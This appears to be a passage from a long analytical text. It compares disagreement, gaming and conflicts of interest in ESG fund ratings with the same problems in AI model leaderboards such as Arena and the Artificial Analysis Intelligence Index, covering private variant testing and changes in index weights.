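The two raters' totals are 28 points apart. If A had used B's scores for emissions and labour but kept its own weights, its total would have been 50 instead of 70, so measurement accounts for 20 of those points. Using B's relative weights for those two topics takes off another 2.5, and adding lobbying takes off the last 5.5.

For the real raters, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. An investor who thinks a rater puts too little weight on emissions can recalculate the rating, but one who doubts the emissions score has to investigate the company. Raters may judge labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of lawsuits, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other. Berg and his colleagues also found that raters who thought well of a company overall tended to score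 it higher on individual topics, so the separate scores are less independent than they look. AI safety scoreboards also depend on choices about which harms to count and how to test for them, so they can disagree in the same way.

Raters can also change old scores. In *Is History Repeating Itself?* (2021), Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared two downloads of what should have been the same historical data from Refinitiv, another large rater. The median overall score was 18% lower in the later download. Companies with high scores later had better stock returns in the rewritten data, but not in the original. An investor who used the later download to test whether scores predicted returns would have found a pattern that nobody could have traded on at the time.

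The European Union now regulates these raters under Regulation 2024/3005, which came into force in January 2025 and has applied since 2 July 2026. A rater based in the EU needs authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, and one based elsewhere needs a form of recognition to sell its ratings there. Raters must publish their methods and main assumptions, and disclose whether a rating concerns risks to the company, the company's effect on the world, or both. They must present environmental, social and governance ratings separately, or disclose the weights if they combine them. The legal entity that issues the ratings may not sell consulting, audits or credit ratings. The authority can fine a rater up to 10% of its annual turnover.

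The regulation deliberately leaves the choice of method to the raters, and the authority may not interfere with the content of a rating. Publishing weights addresses the 6% of the disagreement that investors could most easily have corrected themselves. Publishing methods should help them understand the 56% that comes from differences in measurement, though it won't tell them which rater measured a company correctly. The rules against side businesses address some of the conflicts of interest seen in fund recommendations, but companies are still allowed to pay to be rated.

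The first link in the chain, between the rating and real quality, was therefore weak from the start. A globe accurately reflected Sustainalytics' assessment of a fund's holdings, but another competent rater could easily have reached a different one.

### Where investors moved their money

The launch was an unusually good test of whether ratings steer investors, because it added almost no new information. Funds already published their holdings, and investors could already get the Sustainalytics scores, but few had a practical way to combine them. *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2018) used Morningstar's records to track US funds for nine months before the launch and 11 months after it. Before the launch, future one-globe and five-globe funds had similar flows. Relative to the average fund, five-globe funds then gained about 4% of their assets in flows over the next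 11 months, and one-globe funds lost about 6%.

Hartzmark and Sussman estimate that five-globe funds received $24 billion to $32 billion more than they would have without the ratings, and that one-globe funds received $12 billion to $15 billion less. US funds as a whole were losing about 0.4% of their assets a month to net withdrawals, so the typical five-globe fund took in roughly as much money as investors withdrew, while the typical one-globe fund lost 0.9% a month.

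Whether a fund had two, three or four globes made no detectable difference to how much money it attracted. A fund just below the cutoff for five globes attracted less money than a nearly identical fund just above it, by about 0.6% of assets a month. Dropping from two globes to one reduced flows by about 0.4% of assets a month. Morningstar displayed each fund's exact percentile beside its globes in smaller type, but most investors seem to have ignored it. The exception was the worst 3% of funds, which lost even more investor money than other one-globe funds. Overall, investors responded to the globes about as strongly as to a change in a fund's stars.

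Five-globe funds did not do better afterwards. Weighted by size, they earned 1.34% a month more than the risk-free rate, compared with 1.90% for one-globe funds. Other performance measures narrowed the gap to as little as 0.16 percentage points, and several of the results could have been due to chance. Eleven months is too short a period to show that sustainable funds do worse in general, but these figures give no reason to buy five-globe funds for their returns.

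Many people apparently did expect better returns. Hartzmark and Sussman showed descriptions of funds to 269 business students and 576 online participants, assigning the globes at random. Both groups expected the five-globe fund to earn more and be less risky. The students put $108 more of a hypothetical $1,000 into the five-globe fund than into the one-globe fund. After controlling for their expectations of risk and return, the difference was $48, which may reflect how much they valued sustainability for its own sake. That estimate is rough because it relies on seven-point scales to measure all their beliefs about a fund's prospects.

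The participants may also have misunderstood what they were buying. In a separate survey, 79% of people thought that a "sustainable" company had good environmental practices, and no other topic got a majority. The globes combine the environment with labour relations, boards and much else, so a fund could earn its fifth globe largely because the companies it owned had well-run boards.

### Nine months of trading for globes

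The response at the cutoffs gave managers a reason to care about small changes in their scores. *Sustainability or Performance?* (Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, 2021) examined what 1,953 US stock funds bought and sold between mid-2015 and September 2017. Only 30 had names suggesting a sustainability mandate. The paper focused on funds within 2.5 percentiles of the cutoffs for one or five globes, which had the most to gain or lose from a small change.

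From the launch until the end of 2016, these funds bought more shares with high ESG scores and sold more with low ones, which they had not done before. Funds near the middle cutoffs, where investors were indifferent, did not change their trading in this way, and neither did index funds, whose managers can't choose their shares. It is hard to see why a general enthusiasm for sustainable companies would have affected only active managers close to a cutoff that mattered to investors.

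For those nine months, the globes did steer fund managers. The funds really did own different companies, even if the managers' motive was commercial.

Trading toward higher sustainability scores cost the funds' investors money. Gantchev and colleagues measured how far each fund's purchases of high-scoring shares and sales of low-scoring ones exceeded its usual pattern. A fund with one standard deviation more of this trading later earned about 0.75 percentage points a year less, or 2.55 points less if it was close to the rating cutoffs. These are monthly effects converted to yearly rates, and the pattern lasted only nine months, so no fund would have lost that much over a full year from this trading. The estimated loss also depends on the method. Funds at the 75th percentile for this trading earned 1.13 points a year less than funds at the 25th before adjusting for risk, and between 0.28 and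 0.55 points less after.

The losses came from the trades. High-scoring shares that the funds had just bought did badly, and low-scoring shares they had just sold did well, but high-scoring shares they kept did not do badly. This is evidence against blaming Donald Trump's election in November 2016, which helped oil and coal companies. A political shock to sustainable companies should also have hurt the shares that the funds kept.

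Two explanations for the poor trades are plausible. In an earlier draft, Gantchev and colleagues argued that globe-seeking funds had pushed up the price of high-scoring shares and pushed down the price of low-scoring ones, so funds that cared only about performance could profit by trading against them. The later version leaves the cause open, because the managers may instead have bought shares for their ESG scores without doing their usual research.

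From January to September 2017, the globes had no significant effect on flows, and managers near the cutoffs no longer traded to improve their ratings. A rough calculation suggests why they stopped. An average amount of globe-driven trading raised a fund's chance of an upgrade by about 1.4 percentage points. Five globes brought in about 0.32% of assets a month, and since about 80% of funds kept their rating from one month to the next, a fund could expect to hold it for about five months. The expected gain was therefore 0.014 × 0.32% × 5, or 0.02% of assets. Investors withdrew about 0.09% in response to the poorer returns from this trading. Managers close to a cutoff had better odds, and avoiding a downgrade was worth something too, but the gain would have had to be four times larger to break even.

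It is less certain why investors stopped responding. Perhaps everyone who wanted a sustainable fund had already bought one. Hartzmark and Sussman expected the flows to shrink once investors had moved to the funds they preferred. But 277 funds rose to five globes in the first 18 months and 334 fell to one, so investors who cared about the rating had plenty of reasons to move again. Google searches for the globes didn't decline either. Gantchev and colleagues think investors learned that more globes tended to mean lower returns. In 2016, a fund that rose to five globes while its returns were in the bottom tenth lost an additional 1.2% of its assets in a month, which fits this explanation. Gantchev and colleagues concede that some investors may not have been watching for changes.

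Morningstar revised the globes twice, but Gantchev and colleagues, who tracked fund flows until September 2020, found no effect from the revised versions. Changes in a fund's star rating continued to affect flows over the same years. The second link thus held for less than a year among ordinary US stock funds, and the third ended soon after because managers had been responding to the flows.

### A label for low-carbon funds

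On 30 April 2018, Morningstar introduced a narrower label, the Low Carbon Designation, which is shown as a leaf and which a fund either has or doesn't. To qualify, a fund needed an average carbon risk score below 10 out of 100 over the previous 12 months and less than 7% of its assets in companies involved in fossil fuels. These thresholds are fixed, so any number of funds could qualify.

Ceccarelli, Ramelli and Wagner (2020), in *Low Carbon Mutual Funds*, studied about 13,600 funds in Europe and the United States, nearly a fifth of which got the label on the first day. Morningstar had not warned investors or managers. Labelled funds' monthly flows then rose by 0.36 percentage points relative to other funds, which added up to 2.9% of assets by the end of 2018. The effect was larger for funds with few globes, where the label would have been more surprising, and for funds with many stars. Flows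 also changed for funds that gained or lost the label over the following year.

Managers also responded, cutting their holding in the average high-carbon company by 0.0017% of the fund's assets each month. For an average fund of $1.7 billion, that is $28,900 per company. At that rate, selling for all 17 months in the data would remove just under a tenth of a typical holding.

Some managers may have been chasing the label, but most probably weren't. Funds whose scores were too high to qualify easily also sold high-carbon shares. Once Ceccarelli and colleagues allowed for a company's carbon score, its involvement in fossil fuels made no significant difference to whether funds sold its shares, even though fossil fuel involvement was one of the two tests for the label. Managers already knew which companies sold oil, but the carbon scores were new to them, and they seem to have used the scores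 as information.

One drawback of the label was that the funds with the lowest carbon scores were more volatile than funds with middling scores, even though low-carbon companies have steadier share prices on average. The low-scoring funds held a lot of technology, retail and health-care shares and few in energy or materials, so their holdings tended to rise and fall together.

Gantchev and colleagues also tested the low-carbon label and found no effect on flows. This contradicts the larger study less than it seems to, because Gantchev's test covers only US stock funds and runs to 2020, while two-thirds of the funds in the larger study were European and its main estimate comes from the first eight months. The globes had also affected flows in their first nine months. But the American funds in the larger study also gained money relative to others after the launch, so geography can't be the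 whole explanation. The low-carbon label is good evidence that a new and specific rating gets attention, but weaker evidence that the attention lasts.

### Greener on reporting day

Green window dressing is possible because US funds report their holdings to the regulator every month, but the public sees only the holdings at the end of each fiscal quarter. A fund can buy shares with high ESG scores shortly before the quarter ends and sell them shortly after.

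Outsiders can't directly see what a fund owns between reports, but they can infer what it probably owns from its returns, which are available throughout the quarter. Suppose that shares with high ESG scores beat those with low scores by 1% one day. A fund full of high-scoring shares will usually gain more from this than other funds do. A fund's ESG beta measures how strongly its returns move with this gap between high- and low-scoring shares.

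Parise and Rubin (2025), in *Green Window Dressing*, found that funds' ESG betas rose shortly before reporting dates and fell soon after. An earlier version of the paper put the exposure of ESG funds 31% higher just before disclosure than just after. High-scoring shares also rose in price in the days before funds reported and then fell back, as you would expect if many funds were buying and selling the same shares at the same time.

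Other researchers have found the same thing by comparing a fund's actual returns with those its published portfolio would have earned. *Do Sustainability Ratings Induce ESG Window-Dressing by Mutual Funds?* (Chen, Chen and You) finds that after Morningstar introduced its ratings, published portfolios began to look greener than the funds' actual returns suggested. The gap grew more among funds near a rating threshold and funds that called themselves sustainable. *Do Mutual Funds Dress their Greens?* (Andrikogiannopoulou, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 15% of funds have done this since 2016. These funds attracted about as much money as genuinely green ones, so investors apparently couldn't tell them apart.

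This seems to conflict with the finding that managers stopped pursuing globes after 2016. The difference may arise partly because Gantchev's sample contained hardly any funds sold as sustainable, whose customers keep caring about ESG. Cost may also matter. Holding high-scoring shares all year had hurt returns, but holding them for a few days around a reporting date mostly avoids that. In an earlier version of their paper, Parise and Rubin found that funds that held them briefly had higher risk-adjusted returns and attracted more money. Managers who found it too expensive to hold the shares all year might therefore still find it worthwhile to hold them around reporting dates.

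The 2018 change to Morningstar's method doesn't solve this. Averaging a fund's score over time reduces what a manager gains by holding greener stocks for one report, but if the manager does it for every report, the average is as inflated as the individual scores. Morningstar could do better by asking for holdings on random dates, or by checking the published portfolio against the fund's returns, as the researchers did.

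### Did the companies get cleaner?

When a fund buys shares, it usually buys them from another investor, so the purchase can help the company only indirectly. If enough funds want the shares, the price rises and stays up, and the company can then raise money for new projects more cheaply. Executives who own shares may also want to please the funds. Any price rise caused by funds seeking more globes in 2016 was probably too brief to make raising money much cheaper or to give executives much reason to please the funds.

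*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) calculates that sustainable investors had changed companies' cost of raising money through the stock market by 0.0044 percentage points, far too little to determine whether a company builds a coal plant or a wind farm. Other investors buy most of the shares that sustainable investors refuse to hold, and they need only a slightly better return to do so.

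Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) looked at the companies themselves in *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* Funds that called themselves responsible did own companies with less pollution, safer workplaces and more satisfied employees, but the companies were already like that when the funds chose them. To test whether the funds also improved the companies, the economists used the money that flowed into responsible funds after Morningstar launched the globes. They found no significant change in how the companies behaved, so the most direct test of the fourth link did not support it. But the extra money was modest and the globes affected flows only briefly, so the test can't rule out that a larger and longer-lasting flow would do more.

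A larger flow might even be harmful. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023), Hartzmark, one of the two economists who measured the flows to five-globe funds, and Kelly Shue compared how clean and dirty companies react when raising money gets easier or harder. Clean companies barely changed, since they had few emissions to cut, but dirty companies polluted more when raising money was expensive, perhaps because cleaner equipment pays off slowly and companies short of cash are quick to postpone it. The average dirty company emitted about 261 times as much greenhouse gas per dollar of sales as the average clean one, so a clean company that eliminated its emissions would reduce the total by less than a dirty company of the same size that cut its own by 0.4%. Hartzmark and Shue inferred these reactions from ordinary swings in companies' finances, but a boycott by sustainable funds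 might work differently, for example by embarrassing the board.

The more encouraging evidence concerns investors who keep their shares and complain. In *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (2021), Azar, Duro and colleagues studied BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds. The firms focused their private talks on large emitters in which they had big stakes, and companies in which they owned more went on to emit less. This is a correlation, and the firms may have owned more of companies that were going to cut emissions anyway.

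Morningstar's formula gave managers no reason to buy shares in a heavy polluter with a low ESG score and press it to change. The purchase would lower the fund's score immediately, and even after three years of pressure, the score would recover only if Sustainalytics raised the company's. Selling the shares would raise the fund's score immediately, even if the buyer had no interest in changing the company.

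## Private testing, paid services and the Arena leaderboard

Morningstar bases a fund's globe rating on the holdings the fund reports, which a manager can adjust before the reporting date to make them look better. Arena, the best-known leaderboard for AI models, gathers its own evidence by asking members of the public to vote on answers without telling them which models wrote them. A developer can't easily rig those votes, but it can try out many versions of a model before choosing which one voters see.

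### From blind votes to scores

Arena launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later used the name LMArena. Visitors choose between two answers or declare a tie before the site reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible don't count toward the rankings. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that visitors had cast more than 82 million votes by mid-2026.

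A plain win rate would reward models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one will beat the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or 0.562, and A should win 1 ÷ 1.562 of the votes, about 64%. If B also leads C by 100 points, the formula predicts that A will win 76% of the votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena's software is designed to find the scores that make the votes it has collected most likely.

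The scores are uncertain because each model gets a limited number of votes. For a model facing evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, the margin of error is roughly 681 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is about 22 points after 1,000 votes and 11 after 4,000. Arena therefore gives two models the same rank if the votes don't establish which is better.

Even a precise Arena score measures only what the site's visitors like, on the questions they choose to ask. One published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Visitors also seem to like bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. Arena can adjust for such features by adding them to its formula, which it calls style control, but this corrects only for the features Arena has chosen to measure.

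### The Maverick that voters saw

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. Some users were puzzled, because the Maverick they could use seemed worse than models ranked below it. Arena explained in a statement on 8 April, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that voters had seen a different version, an experimental model that Meta had customised to appeal to human judges. Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer". It published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests, which it calls battles, added the downloadable version so that it could earn its own score, and tightened its rules.

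The score was accurate for the model that voters had seen. Arena's ranking seems to have influenced what Meta built, but anyone who chose Maverick because of its score got a different model.

### Twenty-seven variants before one launch

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a much broader critique, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which drew on records of two million battles and examined 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. They disclosed this and explained that the study began with their suspicion in 2024 that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models to voters too rarely.

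Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes. To find them, the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models who had made them. Arena automatically discards the votes in such battles, so this did not affect the scores. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before the launch of Llama 4 and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images, which brought its total to 43. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it, and Meta may have had the most partly because it was about to launch a new model. But Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its detailed reply.

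The timing of earlier releases also suggests that developers tested several models at once. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it the next day with another version. Google is unlikely to have built a new model from scratch in that week.

Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs, and concluded that Arena had told only certain developers that they could test many models and publish the best. Arena replied that any developer could test as many as its capacity allowed, and that large companies tested more because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers had submitted some of those nine for their study.

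Arena also objected to the charge that it had an "unstated policy", because it had published its rules for testing unreleased models back in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to say explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which suggests the old rules had not made this clear. A small lab could have read those rules without realising that its competitors were testing dozens of variants.

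### Luck, taste and the size of the boost

A developer that publishes only its best variant benefits from luck, like a company that incubates ten funds and sells the winner. Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by simulating variants with an average score of 1,200. They summarise the result as a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but their detailed account gives about 50 points from testing 20. The two figures can't describe the same simulation. If scores follow a bell curve, the first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

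Arena complained that the researchers had chosen the spread in their original simulation arbitrarily. The criticism is fair because the size of the gain depends on the spread, and the researchers had no access to the scores of other developers' private variants. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal model. Luck could plausibly produce a gain of that size, since the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each would score about 14 points too high on average.

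The researchers also ran two small experiments on Arena. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. Arena was right, since a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But the researchers' point was that chance alone could lift a model past four others, which helps a developer that can run two private tests and keep the higher score.

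In the second experiment, two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. This gap is harder to attribute to chance, though given the margins of error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 72 points. A single pair also can't show how much Meta gained from testing 27 variants.

The effect of luck on a model's score shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model's first 3,000 votes put it 11 points too high, 3,000 more would cut the error to about 5.5 points, and 30,000 more, instead of 3,000, would cut it to one. But if voters really prefer one variant's answers, its advantage will last. Arena considers this a good thing, arguing that any sizeable gain must come from a better model and that a benchmark should help developers find their best one.

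That argument works only as far as voters' tastes match customers' needs. If a variant wins because it solves more problems, the test helps both the developer and its customers. If it wins because it is chattier or uses more bullet points, the developer has found the variant best suited to Arena and may have passed over one that does better work. The developer can't tell which has happened from private testing alone, so it has to check the winner against other tests.

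In 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a ranking that depends less on taste, for models that carry out long tasks such as writing and running software. It assigns models to users' tasks at random and compares the results. Three of its first five measures relied on users' reactions, such as whether they marked a task as a success. The other two depended little on formatting, since they recorded how quickly a model recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist.

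### Who gets to see the questions

Private testing also gives developers access to questions that voters ask. A developer that runs a model on its own computers receives every question Arena sends to it. When someone else hosts the model, its developer could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had received 29.7% between them.

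Arena also showed some models far more often than others. Models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of battles on a single day, while no model from Reka, a small developer, appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Its calculations correct for unequal exposure, so the imbalance need not bias the scores, but it gives the leading developers more data for improving their next models.

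Part of the dispute over data was about what counts as an open model. Arena said the researchers had understated the share of open models, giving it as 8.8% when Arena's own statistics showed 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the finished model. The paper reports a share of 8.9% for these models and 38.6% when open-weight models are included, which is close to Arena's total.

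Old questions are useful because many of them are asked again. Of the questions Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much such data might help, the researchers trained three versions of a small model, changing only the proportion of training examples that came from Arena. Another AI model then judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users. MMLU is a general-knowledge test with no connection to Arena.

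| Training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena-style questions but did not improve its general knowledge. Arena objected that the result does not show a 112% gain on the leaderboard, because ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena's data, which may have learned to give answers that an AI judge rates more highly than people would. The experiment is good evidence that the data help with Arena-style questions, but it can't show how many points they would add on Arena.

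The researchers also criticised how Arena retired models. They found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% to 89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model keeps a score based on older questions, while the questions visitors ask change. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian or Chinese might have gained from staying.

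Removing a model can also change how the remaining models rank. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common halfway through. When they withdrew one model at the halfway point, the others changed order because the scores still included its early results but none from the second period. Morningstar had a larger version of this problem before 2002, when a fund's stars depended heavily on which other funds it was ranked against.

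### What Arena changed

Arena accepted some of these criticisms. In its reply, it promised to mark retired models clearly, label some scores as provisional, and state explicitly that every developer could test several variants. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes versions of all three, along with rules that address the Maverick problem.

Arena's policy limits the leaderboard to publicly available models, except when a developer wants to launch a model on Arena first. That developer must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of its score appearing and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the developer misses the deadline or releases a different model, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. The developer must also keep the model available to Arena for at least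 30 days.

Under these rules, Meta could not have defended its experimental Maverick by claiming a different interpretation. But the policy does not explain how Arena would discover a mismatch between the tested and released models. Outsiders can examine a downloadable model, but when a model runs only on its developer's computers, Arena largely has to trust the developer. Morningstar had a similar weakness when it relied on surveys in which fund companies described their own bonds.

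Arena now marks the score of any model that a developer tested privately as "preliminary" after its release, until enough new votes come in. In 2025 it had planned to do this only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers more models but lets Arena decide how many votes are enough. The rule resembles the remedy for fund incubation, which is to ignore returns from before the company picked its winner, but it is weaker because it does not require Arena to discard the earlier votes.

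The policy adopts only part of what Singh and colleagues recommended.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Only the developer receives them |
| Limit private variants, perhaps to three at a time | No fixed limit, but Arena's capacity restricts the number |
| Retire proprietary and open models in equal proportions | No such requirement |
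| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more exposure for new and leading models |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or suppress the result, but it can withdraw a private variant at any time, and nobody else learns how that variant did. A reader who sees a new model in first place therefore can't tell whether its developer tried one version or forty. Publishing the number of variants, even without their scores, would let readers estimate how much luck might have helped.

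Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, keeps the rules on identical models and deadlines. It adds that a model must be available worldwide, and drops a line that let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. A developer could use such instructions to make a model behave differently on Arena than it does for customers, even when the underlying model is the same.

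### A leaderboard paid for by developers

Arena was still an academic project for most of the period that Singh and colleagues studied. It became a company in April 2025 and that September began selling AI Evaluations, a service for businesses and AI developers. Customers get detailed analysis and samples of users' feedback, according to TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches AI Evaluations for enterprises and teams*. Felicis, an investment firm that owns part of Arena, has said the customers include the world's leading model developers.

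According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), Arena's annualised revenue, meaning what it would earn in a year at its current pace, rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use rather than a fixed subscription, so a few large developers could reduce that figure quickly by testing less.

Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026, and in October they invested another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla led the October investment, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). At the same time, Arena released an Alignment Index, which extends its ratings from what users like to how AI departs from human values.

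Arena's answer to the conflict of interest is that no one can pay to change a score. In its 2025 funding announcement, LMArena promised to remain "a neutral, open, community-driven space". It has published some of the votes and the software that calculates the rankings, so outsiders can check much of the arithmetic. Voters don't know which model they are judging or whether its developer is a customer. This gives Arena better protection than the British fund platforms had, because their staff chose which funds to recommend and knew which ones paid them.

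But Arena can affect a score without changing any votes. It decides how often to show a model, when to retire it, how many private tests it can run, and when a score stops being preliminary. Outsiders can't fully check those decisions because Arena publishes only part of its data. Singh and colleagues found that the published data leaves out private battles.

A customer may also be able to improve its score with what it buys. Angelopoulos told an interviewer that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that supply human feedback for training AI, The Next Web reported. If a developer uses Arena's feedback to learn what voters like and trains its next model to match, its score can rise without Arena breaking its promise. Arena also shares conversations with developers whose unreleased models it tests, which its policy describes as a way to help them improve those models. Some of those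 improvements will be real, but the ArenaHard experiment suggests others may help mainly on Arena. European rules bar the legal entity that issues ESG ratings from selling consulting, but Arena runs its leaderboard and sells advice based on the same votes.

There is no public evidence that Arena has favoured its paying customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* can't settle the question because its data end in April 2025, five months before the paid service began. The earlier advantages it found for large developers may have come from the number of models they built and from Arena's wish to show visitors the best models. If large developers still have those advantages, that wouldn't be enough to prove they got them by paying Arena.

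A better test would follow the study of S&P's switch to charging bond issuers, which used Moody's grades for the same bonds as a comparison. Researchers would need to know when each developer became a customer, then check whether its models rose on Arena relative to their results elsewhere. They could distinguish favouritism by Arena from a customer's own use of the feedback only if they could also see how Arena had treated each model. They would also have trouble finding a close equivalent of Moody's, because Yupp, the only other startup that ranked models by public vote, closed in March 2026.

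## What composite AI indices say about real work and buyers' choices

Artificial Analysis ranks many of the same models as Arena, but it uses results on a common set of tests instead of public votes. Its Intelligence Index helps a buyer only if models that do well on the tests also do well on the buyer's own work.

### Nine tests in one number

Version 5 of the index came out in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it is a weighted average of nine tests in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter.

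| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for a simulated business project | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office routines across several apps | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real software well enough for its maintainers to accept | 15% | Yes |
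| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete computing tasks by typing commands | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete tasks from real scientific research | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve difficult physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or admit to not knowing | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard questions of reasoning and knowledge | 10% | No |

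Developers can train a model on public questions, so it helps that tests with private ones carry 60% of the weight.

In AA-Briefcase, a model gets files an office worker would have, such as spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts. It has no internet access and up to 500 turns to finish the job. Three AI models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then grade the work, with each check going to one of them. This limits the advantage a developer could get if its own model did all the judging. Across the whole index, AI models do at least part of the grading on tests that carry 60% of the weight.

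The choice of grader affects the scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a score of 61 for Claude Opus 5. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its graders and updated one test, and the model's score rose to 63. The order of the models stayed largely the same.

The score leaves out time and cost. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in November with 65, but it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). It also produced almost four times as many tokens (word fragments) as the median model. O'Shei thinks the model suits overnight work, such as checking software or reading legal files, but not live conversations with customers.

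### Losing a lead without changing

Artificial Analysis issued nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. Version 4.0, released in January, had ten tests. None remains in its original form, although four have successors in version 5.

The October revision dropped tests of office work, scientific programming and reading long documents, which together had 25% of the weight in the previous version. It also cut GDP.pdf from 10% to 5%. The freed 30% went to FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. HLE-Diamond and the hard subset of CritPt replaced earlier versions of those tests at the same weights.

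A test that every leading model passes can't separate them. For CritPt, Artificial Analysis left out 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. Suppose two models both solve those 30, and one solves 20 of the remaining 40 while the other solves 10. They would score 71% and 57% on all 70 problems, but 50% and 25% on the remaining 40. If the test makes up 10% of the index, leaving out the 30 problems increases the better model's lead on the index from 1.4 points to 2.5.

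Changing the weights can do more than stretch a lead. The gap between models A and B is:

A's lead = sum over all tests of (weight × (A's score − B's score))

If model A beats model B by 30 points on a test with a 10% weight, the test adds three points to A's index score relative to B's, and A can lose all three if the index drops the test. Switching among the category weights that Artificial Analysis used in January, June and October can also reverse the ranking of two hypothetical models whose abilities stay the same.

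| Category | January | June | October | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, later called Knowledge Work | 25% | 34% | 25% | 70 | 56 |
| Coding | 25% | 24% | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| Science | 25% | 24% | 25% | 50 | 50 |
| General | 25% | 18% | 25% | 40 | 56 |

Under the January weights, B leads A by 55.5 to 55.0. Under the June weights, A leads by 57.4 to 55.5, and in October B leads again. The real revisions also swapped tests within the categories, so they could move models further than in this example. Artificial Analysis explained at the time that the June weights followed a decision to put more emphasis on agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps.

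Something similar happened to two real models in September. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that comparisons showing Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ahead by 66 to 61 used scores from an outdated version of the index. On the current version both models scored 53, a tie that the software company Improvado also reported. The models themselves had stayed the same, as the funds had when their Morningstar stars changed in June 2002.

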